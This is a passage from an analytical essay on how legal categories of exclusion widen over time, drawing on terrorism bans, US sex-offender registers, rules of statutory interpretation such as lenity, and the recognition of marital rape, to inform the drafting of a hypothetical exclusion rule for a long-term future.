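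They also argue that support is fungible, so help with one thing frees resources for another. Congress found in 1996 that foreign terrorist organisations are so tainted by crime that "any contribution to such an organization facilitates that conduct". The argument is convincing for money, since a donor who pays for a clinic leaves the group with more to spend on bombs. It is less convincing for lessons in international law, unless the group would otherwise have paid for them. A captive who cooks for guerrillas frees one of them to fight, but excluding her from asylum deters nobody, because she had no choice.

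The strongest argument for banning membership and fundraising is that it helps police prevent attacks. The Court of Appeal said that police who act early may lack the evidence to prove a plot, but may be too late if they wait. Membership and fundraising are easier to prove, and banning them disrupts the organisation as well as the individuals who carry out attacks. The High Court thought the ordinary criminal law was enough because some of the Bristol defendants already faced charges that carry a life sentence, but the prospect of a long sentence had not prevented the attack.

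The need to prevent attacks justifies making funding and training crimes better than it justifies arresting people for holding signs. UK officials had predicted that the severe penalties under the ban on Palestine Action would "deter rather than embolden individuals". Euronews' *UK Supreme Court to hear appeal against ban on Palestine Action group* (2026) reported that the ban instead failed to quell support for the group and led to mass arrests across the country. This does not show whether the ban prevented attacks, which was its main purpose.

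### Retreats, and the limits of courts

British terrorism law has narrowed in some respects as well as widened. In 2004 the country's highest court ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign suspects without trial, and Parliament replaced that power the next year. The maximum time police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge rose from 7 days to 14 in 2003 and to 28 in 2006, then fell back to 14 in 2011. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 against a power to stop and search people without suspicion, Parliament replaced it with a narrower one. In 2008 British judges forced the government to remove the People's Mujahedin, an Iranian opposition group, from the list of banned organisations.

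These retreats count against the idea that terrorism laws only ever widen. But they limited particular powers or gave relief to a particular group, and left the definition of terrorism as broad as before.

Part of the contrast with Russia is how courts behave. Ammori won in the first court that decided her case. The government had to answer her arguments in public, although it also relied on some secret evidence. In Russia, prosecutors got even the few acquittals of Jehovah's Witnesses overturned.

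But independent courts don't guarantee a different result. Britain banned the Islamist movement Hizb ut-Tahrir in 2024, 21 years after Russia did, on the ground that it promoted and encouraged terrorism. The movement had praised the Hamas attacks of October 2023, so Britain had a specific reason, but the government did not need to show that the movement had carried out any violence itself.

Courts in Britain and the United States have been better at checking procedure, evidence and proportion than at narrowing broad wording. The judges in *Gul* and in the American case about the PKK applied the statutes as broadly as they were written. Litigation is also slow, and Palestine Action had been banned for 16 months by the time its case reached the Supreme Court. Independent judges could do a good deal to stop officials from stretching a narrow exclusion rule, but they would help much less if the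 rule itself were too broad.

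## Why did sex-offender registers come to include minor offences?

American legislators added most minor offences to sex-offender registers by amendment, often after a terrible crime. They had kidnappers and murderers in mind, but they defined who had to register by listing offences, many of which also covered much milder conduct. From the start, the lists included some conduct that hurt nobody.

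### A police list in California

In 1947 California became the first state to make people convicted of sex offences register with the police. According to a chronology from GLAPN, an archive of gay and lesbian history, the law covered consensual sodomy and oral copulation, so men had to register for having sex with other willing men. Many Californians may have thought these men dangerous, but the law did not require evidence that they had hurt anyone.

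Most private sex between consenting adults became legal in California in 1976. Men convicted under the old law stayed on the register, which for many years was mainly a police record. In the 1990s the state began to open it to the public, so an old man could be exposed as a sex offender for something that had been legal for two decades.

In 1997, after a newspaper report about elderly gay men in this position, California legislators let them remove their names from the register. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Revision of Megan's Law Takes Effect*, the state's attorney general backed the change, although his office had drafted the law that opened the register. The current law, as given in Justia's *CA Penal Code § 290.019* (2023), requires officials to remove anyone convicted before 1976 of conduct between consenting adults that the state has since decriminalised.

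### Laws named after children

Congress named each of the three main federal laws after a child who was the victim of a notorious crime.

| Law | Crime | Who had to register | Main new duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Wetterling Act, 1994 | A masked man abducted Jacob, 11, in Minnesota in 1989 | People convicted of sexually violent offences or certain crimes against children | Keep the police informed of their address, usually for ten years |
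| Megan's Law, 1996 | A neighbour with earlier convictions raped and murdered Megan Kanka, 7, in New Jersey in 1994 | No new groups | States had to release information that the public needed for protection |
| Adam Walsh Act, 2006 | A kidnapper murdered Adam, 6, in Florida in 1981 | People convicted of a longer list of offences, and children of 14 or over who had committed the gravest ones | Report in person for 15 years, 25 years or life, with details on a public website |

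Megan's Law made being on a register much worse without adding anyone to it. According to an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety, the state's website must show details including a person's name, photograph, race, date of birth, criminal history, and home address or postcode. Registered people also face limits on working in schools. An exclusion rule could similarly become harsher for the people it already covers.

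These federal laws set minimum standards, and states that ignored them risked losing some federal money. Many states went further. In *US: Sex Offender Laws May Do More Harm Than Good*, Human Rights Watch (2007) reported that more than 600,000 people were on registers. It reviewed state laws and found that at least 32 states required registration for exposing one's genitals, 29 for consensual sex between teenagers, 13 for urinating in public and five for offences related to adult prostitution. Two of the 13 did so only if a child could see.

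Legislators may have included some minor offences unintentionally. A legislator who wants flashers on the register will list indecent exposure, which in some states can also cover a man who urinates behind a bar. Sex between teenagers is harder to explain as an accident. The 2006 federal law exempts consensual sex if the younger person is at least 13 and the older one is no more than four years older, so states that registered these teenagers chose to do so.

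The 2007 counts are a poor guide to the law today. Several states, including Texas in 2011, have since made exceptions for young couples. The number of people on registers kept growing for some time, and Human Rights Watch later put it at 747,000 in 2011. National counts since then have mostly ranged from about 750,000 to 900,000, depending partly on whether they include people in prison or people who have moved to another state.

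Registers also include people who were children when they offended. Human Rights Watch interviewed Sharon D., whom a Michigan court had convicted of fondling her four-year-old sister when Sharon was ten. It also cites a study of children arrested for sexual offences, in which 59% of the offences were touching or fondling, 27% were rape, and the rest involved no contact. Some of these acts did serious harm, so a register that left out all children would omit some people who had seriously harmed others. But a ten-year-old who did not understand what she was doing is very different from the men whose crimes led to the federal laws.

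Michigan even registered people for crimes with no sexual element. According to Michigan Public's *Michigan Supreme Court decision will likely strike hundreds from sex-offender registry* (2024), one man who had held his wife and two children at gunpoint for hours faced 15 years on the register after prison. His crime was serious, but a neighbour who found him on the register would have wrongly assumed it was sexual.

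This growth doesn't look like prevalence-induced concept change, in which people count milder cases because clear ones have become rare. The murders that prompted these laws were heavily publicised, so the worst cases were on people's minds.

### Why adding is easier than removing

Politicians had an electoral incentive to add minor offences to the register. Sarah Tofte of Human Rights Watch said in 2007 that politicians had not done their homework and had spread myths about sex offenders, but a well-informed politician could easily have voted the same way. Politicians who add an offence can tell voters that they have protected children. They will get little thanks for removing one, and opponents can blame them if any of the people removed commits another crime. The people who would benefit most from removals have little political voice. Many would rather not campaign under their own names,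 and some states bar people with serious convictions from voting, at least for a time.

The register is a plausible example of a ratchet. The Legislative Intent Service's *Penal Code Section 290* (2024) lists the bills that changed California's registration statute: nine between 1949 and 1972, none in the next eleven years, and eleven between 1986 and 1993, before the first federal act. The list doesn't show how many of these bills widened the register, and some may have been technical. But it suggests that California legislators had become active on the subject before Congress required anything of them.

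The risk of blame was clearer in Michigan in September 2026, when the state police took more than 20,000 people off the register after a court order. One was Larry Nassar, a former sports doctor who sexually abused hundreds of female athletes, and his removal soon made headlines. A county prosecutor's office complained that the removals compromised public awareness and the protection of victims (Briscoe, 2026, *Nassar among the 20,000 removed from Michigan Sex Offender registary*). Nassar is serving 40 to 175 years in prison, so his listing did little to protect anyone.

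The head of the state police said that his department had not changed the law, and told critics to take their concerns to the legislature (The Daily News' *Court order results in thousands taken off sex offender registry* (2026)). A legislator who had voted for the same removals could not have shifted responsibility to someone else.

### Do registers prevent crime?

If registers prevented many sexual crimes, their growth might be justified despite the harm to people who had done little wrong. There is better evidence that they prevent crimes when the information is given to the police than when it is given to the public.

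Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, studied how reported sexual offences changed as states adopted registration laws, which give the police the addresses of convicted people, and notification laws, which make that information public. They analysed the two policies separately and found that registration reduced reported offences against local victims such as neighbours, apparently because the police knew whom to watch. Freakonomics' *Are Sex Offender Laws Backfiring?* puts the reduction at 13% of the average rate.

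Notification seemed to deter people who were not on a register, perhaps because they feared ending up on one, but it may have made registered people more likely to reoffend. A man who can't find work or a home because people know his record has less to lose by committing another crime.

Whether publishing a register prevents more offences than it causes depends partly on how many people are listed. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a state's register deters 20 first offences a year but raises each listed person's yearly chance of reoffending by 0.1 percentage points. Publication would then cause 5 offences a year if 5,000 people were listed, and 43 if 43,000 were. If the deterrent effect stayed the same, publication would cause more offences than it prevented once the list passed 20,000. People listed for minor offences might be less likely to reoffend than this assumes, but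 listing them would also do less to warn the public.

Later research gives little support to the claim that registers stop convicted people from reoffending. In 2021 the criminologists Kristen Zgoba and Meghan Mitchell combined 18 studies covering about 475,000 people and found no significant effect on reoffending. Their result is consistent with the finding that notification deters people who have never been convicted, because first offences don't count as reoffending.

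Some early supporters of registration changed their minds. Human Rights Watch quotes Patty Wetterling, Jacob's mother, who had campaigned for it. She had assumed that sex offenders reoffended at high rates. When she learned that they did not, she began to doubt the value of telling the public about so many of them.

### Protection or punishment?

For years, American courts did little to stop the growth because they did not regard registration as punishment. The US Constitution forbids a state to increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court held that Alaska's register was a civil measure to protect the public, so the state could apply it to people whose crimes were older than the law. Legislators could then keep adding duties for people already on a register, without another trial or evidence that any of them was still dangerous.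 The drafters of an exclusion rule would probably describe it as protection too, so it might also escape the limits that apply to punishment.

Michigan's register began in 1994 as a list for the police. Later amendments put it online and restricted where people on it could live, work and "loiter". Six people sued, and in *Does v. Snyder* (2016) a federal appeals court ruled that the accumulated duties had become punishment, so the state could not impose them retroactively. The Sex Offense Litigation and Policy Resource Center's *Does v. Snyder* (2017) says the court questioned whether *Smith v. Doe* was still sound. The judges said the state was treating people as "moral lepers", according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's sex offender registry needs reform, U.S. Supreme Court decides* (2017). The Supreme Court declined to hear the state's appeal.

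Other courts had already reached similar conclusions. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Michigan sex offender registration amendments held unconstitutional* reproduces a list from the judgment that includes Maine, Kentucky, Oklahoma, New Hampshire and Alaska. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2008 that the register upheld in *Smith v. Doe* violated the state's constitution.

The Michigan Legislature replaced its law in 2021 but again applied it to old crimes, which led to another series of rulings:

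- In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the state could not retroactively lengthen people's time on the register or increase their reporting duties.
- The same year, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by five votes to two that registering people for nonsexual crimes was "cruel or unusual punishment".
- In December 2025 it held that the 2021 law was a punishment but not a cruel or unusual one, in a case described in Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Justices Waive Away Arguments Against Sex-Offender Law* (2025).
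- In July 2026, in *People v. Ellis*, it considered a man who had to register for life after pleading guilty to attempted unarmed robbery, because of a sex case from 1983. ACSOL, which campaigns against registration laws, reports that the court found this cruel or unusual too.
- On 9 September 2026 it ruled that the 2021 law could not extend registration for crimes committed before July 2011.

About 43,000 people had been registered or required to register in Michigan. Within days of the last ruling, the police had removed nearly half of them.

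That order had far more effect than the rulings on nonsexual crimes, but it did little to separate serious offences from minor ones because it removed people according to when they had committed their crimes. Nassar came off the register, while someone convicted of a much milder offence in 2015 could stay on. It is harder for people to get off the register by showing that they are harmless. SADO's *Post-Kardasz challenges to Michigan's sex offender registry*, a guide from the state's public defenders for appeals, suggests that future challengers bring evidence such as a formal risk assessment.

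### Did narrowing need the courts?

Legislators have sometimes narrowed registers without a court order. In 2017 California passed a law replacing lifetime registration for everyone with three tiers, of ten years, twenty years and life. Prosecutors, including the district attorney of Los Angeles County, supported it because the register, with about 100,000 people on it, had become too long for the police to tell whom to watch. The 2019 version of the statute still required people to register "for the rest of his or her life", but the 2024 version requires them to register for a specified period.

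So workload mattered in California, but changed opinion did more to help the gay men who left the register in 1997. Opinion alone worked slowly, though, as the state had decriminalised their conduct 21 years earlier and removed their names only after embarrassing publicity.

California's courts were less reliable in protecting people from registration for minor offences. In 1983 the state's supreme court overturned an order that a man register for soliciting an undercover officer in a public restroom. Two decades later, in *In re Alva*, it overruled that decision because it no longer considered registration a punishment.

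The court also reversed itself on compulsory registration for sex with teenagers. Adults who had consensual oral sex with someone under 18 had to register, but those who had intercourse did not. The court struck down this difference in 2006 by six to one and restored it in 2015 by five to two, as SCOCAblog's *Johnson v. Department of Justice* describes. In 2020 legislators gave judges discretion in many of these cases, partly because the old rule treated gay people more harshly. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, received death threats.

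Courts were therefore not always necessary, but they made the largest single reduction, in a state where legislators had kept trying to preserve retroactive registration. Lawsuits can also work for people who are too unpopular to campaign. The first Michigan plaintiffs sued under the name Doe, and in the later case everyone on the register was automatically represented, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *What You Need to Know about DOES III*. In the California legislature, registered people depended on allies voters already trusted on crime, such as an attorney general or a district attorney. A group excluded from a share of the long-term future would need a court that would hear its case or an ally that still had a vote.

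## Can rules of interpretation stop a category from widening?

Rules of interpretation can slow the growth of a category, but only if independent judges apply them to reasonably precise wording. They can limit widening by interpretation, but they can't stop legislators from changing the text. Most of them come from criminal law, where a broad reading of a statute can send someone to prison.

### Four ways to hold a law still

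The most basic device is the principle of legality, under which an act is a crime only if a law already forbade it. This rules out retroactive offences and punishment by analogy, in which a judge applies a law against one thing to something similar. People can then find out in advance what they may do, and officials can't make up an offence to fit someone they want to punish.

Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubt about the reach of a penal law in favour of the accused. Corriston (2024) traces the rule to judges who thought the penalties of their day too harsh and read penal statutes narrowly "to stem the march to the gallows". Its modern defenders argue that the public should have fair notice of what is criminal and that only a legislature should decide what to punish.

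When a general phrase follows a list, courts often read the phrase to cover only things like those listed. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court gives the example of a zoo rule that visitors must not pet, feed, yell at or throw things at the animals, "or otherwise disturb them". A visitor who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it but has not broken the rule, because everything listed involves interfering with an animal directly.

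Courts can also strike down a law for vagueness, as the Supreme Court did with Jacksonville's ordinance against loafers. *Ad Hoc Constructions of Penal Statutes* (Johnson, 2024) explains that a vague law in effect lets other people define the crime, which invites arbitrary enforcement. Judges can also take a milder approach, called vagueness avoidance, in which they keep the law but read it narrowly enough to make it clear.

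An exclusion rule would probably need protection against vagueness more than it would need lenity. Johnson distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has a few distinct meanings, from vagueness, where it has endless borderline cases. "Harmful" is mostly vague. People can doubt whether a very strict religious upbringing is harmful without being torn between two meanings of the word. A judge who applied lenity only to ambiguous terms might therefore not apply it to "harmful". Drafters could avoid this problem by stating that borderline cases fall outside the rule.

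### The stolen aeroplane

In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had transported a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. He had been sentenced to three years in prison and fined $2,000 under a 1919 law against moving stolen motor vehicles between states. The law listed cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Read literally, that phrase could include an aeroplane.

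Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, overturned the conviction. He thought "vehicle" made most people picture something that moves on land, and everything on the list moved on land. Aeroplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody in Congress mentioned them in the debates. Holmes conceded that criminals seldom study the law before they steal, but he thought they deserved fair warning in ordinary language. He wrote that judges should not extend a statute "simply because it may seem to us that a similar policy applies".

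The decision stopped a clear case of horizontal creep, even though stealing an aeroplane is at least as bad as stealing a car. But the exclusion lasted only until 1945, when Congress added aircraft to the law.

### The riot at the Capitol

*Fischer* involved harder wording, and the judges split six to three. Joseph Fischer allegedly joined the crowd that broke into the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and delayed the certification of the presidential election. One of the seven charges against him carried up to 20 years in prison and came from a law Congress passed in 2002, after auditors for the energy company Enron destroyed documents that might have incriminated the company. The first part of the provision punishes anyone who corruptly alters, destroys, mutilates or conceals a record, document or other object to keep it from being used in an official proceeding. The second part punishes anyone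 who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding".

Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the second part covers only interference with evidence and other things used in the proceeding. If it covered every kind of obstruction, Congress would have had little reason to write the first part, or many of the other obstruction offences, some of which carry much shorter sentences. The government acknowledged that, on its reading, a peaceful protester could conceivably face 20 years in prison.

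Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied in dissent that people who force a proceeding to stop have plainly obstructed it. Congress had not foreseen a riot, she wrote, but "statutes often go further than the problem that inspired them". She accepted that a list can limit a catch-all phrase that follows it, but she read this statute as two separate prohibitions, one about objects and the other about proceedings. She compared it to a football rule that suspends any player who (1) kicks an opponent to remove him from the game or (2) otherwise interrupts the game. Players who storm the field break the second part even if they injure no opponent.

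Barrett's argument about grammar is the stronger one, so drafters who want a list to limit a general phrase should put both in one sentence and make both concern the same kind of victim or object.

The judges did agree about an example that resembles an exclusion rule. Roberts imagined a football league that forbids players to grab or twist an opponent's equipment in order to injure him, "or otherwise attack, assault, or harm any player". He thought a player who hurts an opponent's feelings with insults would not break this rule, and Barrett agreed. So "harm" leaves out offence when it appears in a list of physical attacks, even though the rule doesn't explicitly exclude it.

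Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with Roberts, pointed out that the same reading also leaves out much worse conduct. If one player shot or poisoned another, the league would expect someone to call the police, not a referee. With an exclusion rule for the long-term future, there might be no other authority to deal with what the rule leaves out. If its drafters listed only the cruelties they knew about, a strict reader could let through something far worse that nobody had invented when they wrote the list.

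### When Germany allowed punishment by analogy

In 1935, Germany replaced the principle of legality, "no punishment without law", with "no crime without punishment". Judges could now punish an act if they found that the national conscience demanded it, whether or not it broke any law. *Penal Congress*, a news report from that August in Papers Past, describes how Franz Gürtner, the justice minister, explained the change to lawyers from 51 countries.

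The Nazi-led government of Danzig, a self-governing city on the Baltic, copied the new rule within weeks. Three opposition parties complained to the League of Nations, which guaranteed the city's constitution, and the League asked the Permanent Court of International Justice (1935) for an opinion. Under the city's decrees, a judge could punish an act that no law directly covered if the act fell within the "fundamental conception" of an existing penal law and deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling".

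On paper, the first condition kept judges close to the existing law. But the international court found the decrees unconstitutional, by nine votes to three, because both conditions depended on what an individual judge or prosecutor believed. The city's representative defined sound popular feeling as a conviction that matches the strict demands of morality. The court answered that this covered everything people consider right or wrong according to their ethics or religion, and that opinions about it would vary from person to person, so nobody could know in advance what was a crime.

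A rule that excluded torture "and whatever is wrong for the same reasons" would have a similar defect, because readers who were sure that a religion was wicked could usually find some resemblance between its practices and torture.

The German case also shows that a written principle can do little against a determined government. Germany had put the principle of legality into its constitution in 1919, but the government later widened the criminal law both through analogy and by rewriting the law against a group it already wanted to punish. The historian Grau notes that the amendment of June 1935 also brought in harsher provisions on sex between men.

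After the war, states moved in the other direction. Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly, forbids them to extend those definitions by analogy, and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. But the statute's list of crimes against humanity ends with "other inhumane acts of a similar character" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury. In 2021 the court used this phrase to convict Dominic Ongwen, a Ugandan rebel commander, of forced marriage, which is not on the list. Few people would object to that result, but it shows that a catch-all can widen a category even under a rule of strict interpretation.

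### Rules that exclude people and parties

The 1951 Refugee Convention contains an exclusion rule in the full sense. Article 1F denies refugee status to anyone if there are serious reasons for considering that the person has done one of three things:

- committed a war crime, a crime against peace or a crime against humanity
- committed a serious non-political crime before being admitted to the country of refuge
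- been guilty of acts contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations

In its 2003 guidelines, the UN refugee agency treats this list as complete and advises governments to read it narrowly, because a mistake could send someone back to persecution. It also calls for a full assessment of what each individual did. The American rules on material support, applied without such an assessment, barred a woman whom guerrillas had kidnapped.

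The third clause has been the hardest to keep narrow, since the purposes of the United Nations cover a great deal. Restrictive interpretation has prevented some of its widening, but not all. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council declared terrorism contrary to those purposes, and in 2006 the British Parliament passed a law under which encouraging terrorism could count too. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court resisted a broad reading, holding that the clause sets a high threshold and that the conduct must have an international dimension. Five years later the European Union's highest court accepted that the clause could apply to a man who had helped send volunteers to fight in Iraq, although nobody had shown that he took part in an attack himself.

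Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights says that nothing in the convention gives anyone a right to destroy the rights of others. In 1957 the European Commission of Human Rights relied on it to reject a complaint from the banned German Communist Party. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights applied it to a man in England who had put up a poster in his window calling for "Islam out of Britain". The poster was hostile, but one man displaying a poster is very different from a party that aims at dictatorship. In 2015 the court stressed that Article 17 applies only in extreme cases.

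The court has also limited what people lose under Article 17. In 1961 it held that a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army kept his rights to liberty and a fair trial, because he was not using those rights to destroy anyone else's. An exclusion rule could copy this limit. A group that wanted to torture people could lose the power to do so but keep everything else, including the right to argue that the panel had made a mistake.

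Germany's constitution allows its Constitutional Court to ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. When the court banned the Communist Party in 1956, it said that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success. The court reversed that position in 2017. It found that the National Democratic Party (NPD), a small neo-Nazi party, did want to abolish democracy, but refused to ban it because there was no sign that the party might succeed. The court therefore narrowed the category through interpretation alone, even though doing so benefited a very unpopular party.

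Legislators responded within months by amending the constitution so that the court could cut off state funding to a party with such aims even if it was too weak to achieve them. In January 2024 the court cut off funding for six years to the same party, by then renamed Die Heimat.

The 2017 test offers much less protection to Alternative for Germany (AfD), which came second in the 2025 federal election with about 21% of the vote. That May, Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the party as a confirmed extremist organisation, mainly because of what it called an ethnic idea of who belongs to the German people, but suspended the label within days, after the party challenged it in court. The label does not ban the party. Only the government or one of the two houses of parliament can ask for a ban, and none had done so by the end of 2025. Supporters of a ban argue that waiting until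 the party governs would be reckless, while opponents argue that a ban would silence millions of voters and might strengthen the party.

A party of that size clearly could succeed, so a ban would depend mostly on the party's aims. Aims are harder to prove than acts, and a ban based on them is more open to the suspicion that rivals are removing a competitor. Under the 2017 test, courts cannot ban parties that are too weak to do damage, but they must still judge the aims of strong ones, where a ban would be most divisive.

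### How often does lenity decide a case?

Johnson examined all 43 cases from the 2013 to 2022 terms in which the US Supreme Court interpreted a penal statute. The Court chose the narrower reading in 27 cases and the broader one in 16. In the last three terms, it chose the broader reading in only one of twelve cases. These results suggest that judges can resist widening, but they seldom gave the traditional rules as their reason. The table covers the 27 narrow decisions.

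| Rule | Raised in briefs or at the hearing | Mentioned with approval by the Court | Relied on by the Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenity | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Vagueness avoidance | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Avoiding other constitutional problems | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Presumption against intruding on state law | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Presumption that a crime needs a guilty mind | 5 | 4 | 3 |

In 19 of the 27 cases, the Court relied on none of these rules and based its decision on the ordinary meaning of the particular text. Johnson calls such reasoning ad hoc because it gives little guidance for interpreting the next statute.

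Lenity looks more useful in earlier counts. *Rule of Lenity on the Roberts Court similar to Usage on Roberts* (Blackman, 2009) cites a finding that the Court mentioned lenity in just over a quarter of its criminal-statute cases between 1984 and 2006, but still accepted the government's reading in over 60% of those cases. Johnson describes a study of 2005 to 2017 which found that the Court applied lenity in about a third of cases, but the study included cases in which lenity merely supported a conclusion the judges had reached on other grounds. *Unified Approach to Lenity* (Shadgett, 2022) calls this use a "makeweight".

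Lenity may still have some effect. Lawyers keep raising it, and the reminder may make a narrow reading seem more natural to judges. Justice Neil Gorsuch has written that lenity is "what's at work behind" many of the Court's narrow decisions. The Court also picks its own cases, so the 43 may not be typical.

About a dozen American states have statutes that abolish the rule of lenity, according to *State Anti-Lenity Statutes and Judicial Resistance*, but *Law, Language, and Lenity* reports that courts in such places still apply it. Comparing these states with others therefore wouldn't show what effect the rule has. The courts' persistence suggests that judges care about lenity more than the Supreme Court's opinions imply.

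Lenity may do badly in Johnson's table because judges apply it last. Under the modern version, they turn to it only if a "grievous ambiguity" remains after they have tried every other method of finding the meaning, and by then they have usually made up their minds. The presumption of a guilty mind applies from the start, and the government has to overcome it. The Court relied on that presumption in three of the five cases in which someone raised it. Five cases is a small sample, and lawyers may raise the presumption only when it fits well, but a rule that judges start from has an obvious advantage over one they use only to break ties.

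### Do judges find ambiguity only when they want to?

Critics suspect that judges find no ambiguity in a law when they dislike the defendant, and the rule of lenity leaves room for this. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who opposes a stronger version of the rule, objects that "ambiguity is in the eye of the beholder". SCOTUSblog reports that every federal appeals court has used two different standards for how much doubt the rule requires. Corriston says courts apply the modern rule inconsistently, and *On Lenity* argues that the rule's decline has a racial dimension that judges have not acknowledged.

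Johnson's figures give this only weak support. The Court read white-collar statutes narrowly in 8 cases out of 12 and firearms statutes in 9 out of 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also sided with the defendant in all three drug cases. These figures cover only one court, and most defendants' cases never reach it.

*Fischer* is some evidence against the suspicion. Jackson called the attack on the Capitol a "deep wound" to the nation but voted for the narrower reading. Barrett, whom Donald Trump had appointed, voted for the broader one. The decision left the six other charges against Fischer in place.

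Dislike of a defendant may do more damage before the case reaches the judges, by deterring people from arguing the defendant's side. Defendants with specialist Supreme Court lawyers won a narrow reading in 21 of 30 cases, compared with 5 of 12 for those without. Johnson does not claim that the lawyers caused the difference. At least one outside group filed a brief in all but two of the 43 cases, and the defendants in those two had been accused or convicted under sex-offender laws. Johnson, who has worked as a Supreme Court litigator, suspects that the usual organisations did not want to be associated with them. A group facing exclusion for values considered harmful could also struggle to find anyone to argue for a narrow reading.

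### Wording that holds

Closed lists of acts seem to be the hardest to widen through interpretation. Holmes could compare an aeroplane with the vehicles on a list, whereas a judge in Danzig had only popular feeling to go by. The Refugee Convention supports this, since its broadest clause refers to purposes and principles instead of particular crimes. A catch-all at the end of a list makes the list easier to widen, though less so if the catch-all requires something definite, such as serious bodily injury.

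Requiring an act also protects people who merely hold an unpopular belief. A rule that excludes "value systems" would lack that protection, because it would exclude people for what they want. Drafters could instead make exclusion depend on whether a group has tortured anyone or taken concrete steps to do so. The protection is weaker where speech counts as an act, as it did for the man with the poster. Requiring intent would also spare people who caused harm by accident or under threat.

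The panel's instructions should begin with the rule for doubtful cases, and that rule should put the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude. If the rule comes last, panel members who have already decided that a group is harmful may never reach it.

A closed list, however, permits harmful conduct that its drafters failed to foresee, and with superintelligent help people might devise cruelties that no list includes. Drafters could allow amendments, but these can also widen the category, as when American legislators extended sex-offender registers one offence at a time. Forbidding all additions would prevent this growth but leave the victims of any new cruelty unprotected for as long as the rule lasted.

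## Would resisting wider concepts of harm have blocked moral progress?

A blanket refusal to widen concepts of harm would have delayed or prevented some changes that almost everyone now welcomes. English courts did not generally recognise rape within marriage until 1991, and respectable opponents had argued that forced sex within marriage was a different kind of act from rape. But changes like this one mostly extended protection to people who lacked it. An exclusion rule might also require everyone who had defended the old rule to lose their standing in society, which these changes did not.

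### A husband's immunity

The English judge Matthew Hale wrote that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because in marrying him she had given a consent "which she cannot retract". His treatise was published in 1736, long after his death. *Marital Rape* (1989), an article arguing for reform in Singapore, notes that Hale cited no authority for this claim. In 1631 a court had convicted Lord Audley of rape for holding his wife down while a servant raped her, and apparently nobody argued that a husband was immune. John Stuart Mill, the author of the harm principle, attacked the husband's power in 1869. In *Consent to Marital Rape*, O'Donovan quotes his complaint that a husband could enforce on his wife "the lowest degradation of a human being".

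Judges began to make exceptions in 1949. By the late 1970s a wife could withdraw her consent through a separation order or an injunction, but not by leaving her husband and filing for divorce. O'Donovan compares choosing the right legal step to playing roulette.

The case for abolishing the immunity was that wives had the same interest in refusing sex as other women. In 1980 the Criminal Law Revision Committee, which advised the British government, favoured making husbands liable. According to NZPA's *Husbands open to rape charge?*, the committee found it hard to explain why the law protected unmarried women who lived with a man but not wives. The Singapore article adds that an assault charge was a poor substitute for a rape charge, since the maximum sentence for assault was three months, while a rapist could go to prison for life.

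Opponents warned that the word "rape" was being stretched. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, argued in 1980 that rape is so grave partly because it forces a degrading intimacy on the victim. It suggested that the evil might be "qualitatively different" between people who already had a sexual relationship. By 1984 the British committee had changed its mind. Hansard's *Rape in marriage* records that a narrow majority opposed a general extension, partly because they thought the act would be "of different character" within marriage. Others feared that vindictive wives would make false accusations, or that prosecutions would break up families. In February 1990 a minister was still repeating the committee's view that the question went beyond the scope of the criminal law (Hansard (1990)).

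In *R v R* (1991), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the conviction of a man who had tried to rape his estranged wife. The Times predicted a wave of prosecutions on the front page that carried its report *Marital rape ruled illegal by law lords* (1991). But the New Statesman (2008) reported that few prosecutions and even fewer convictions had followed. A national survey found that current or former partners committed 54% of rapes, but they committed only about 20% of the 676 reported rapes in a study of eight police forces.

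Early experience elsewhere had been similar. Swedish wives rarely used the law in its first dozen years. California prosecuted 28 cases in 1980 and 1981 and won convictions in 25, which does not suggest many baseless accusations. But with so few cases, the change probably protected fewer wives than its supporters had hoped.

### Judges or legislators?

The House of Lords widened the crime of rape by interpretation, and Giles (1992), in *Judicial Law-Making in the Criminal Courts*, argued that the courts had exceeded their powers. The objection is serious under the principle of legality, because the defendant had acted before the ruling. The European Court of Human Rights rejected it in 1995, holding that husbands could have foreseen the change. By then the English courts had been adding exceptions to husbands' immunity for more than forty years.

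O'Donovan instead criticizes the judges for saying that the common law could evolve as the status of women changed, rather than that Hale had been wrong. In O'Donovan's view, they missed the chance to declare that everyone has a right to control their own body. Such a principle would also be safer for people drafting rules, because a category that can grow whenever social opinion changes can grow to cover an unpopular religion as easily as a neglected injury.

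Strict interpretation would have delayed the recognition of marital rape in England, seriously harming the women whose husbands raped them in the meantime, but it need not have prevented that recognition. Legislatures could also end the immunity, as New South Wales did in 1981 and New Zealand in 1985, and the British Parliament confirmed the change by statute in 1994. Hale's mistake would have been permanent only if nobody could amend the rule.

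### When there is no word for it

Sexual harassment had no established name until the mid-1970s. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes how Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept molesting her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she could not explain why she had left and wrote that it was for personal reasons, so officials turned her down. She and other women then compared their experiences and settled on the term "sexual harassment". Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, meaning that people with little influence over shared concepts may lack the ones they need to understand an injury or explain it to others.

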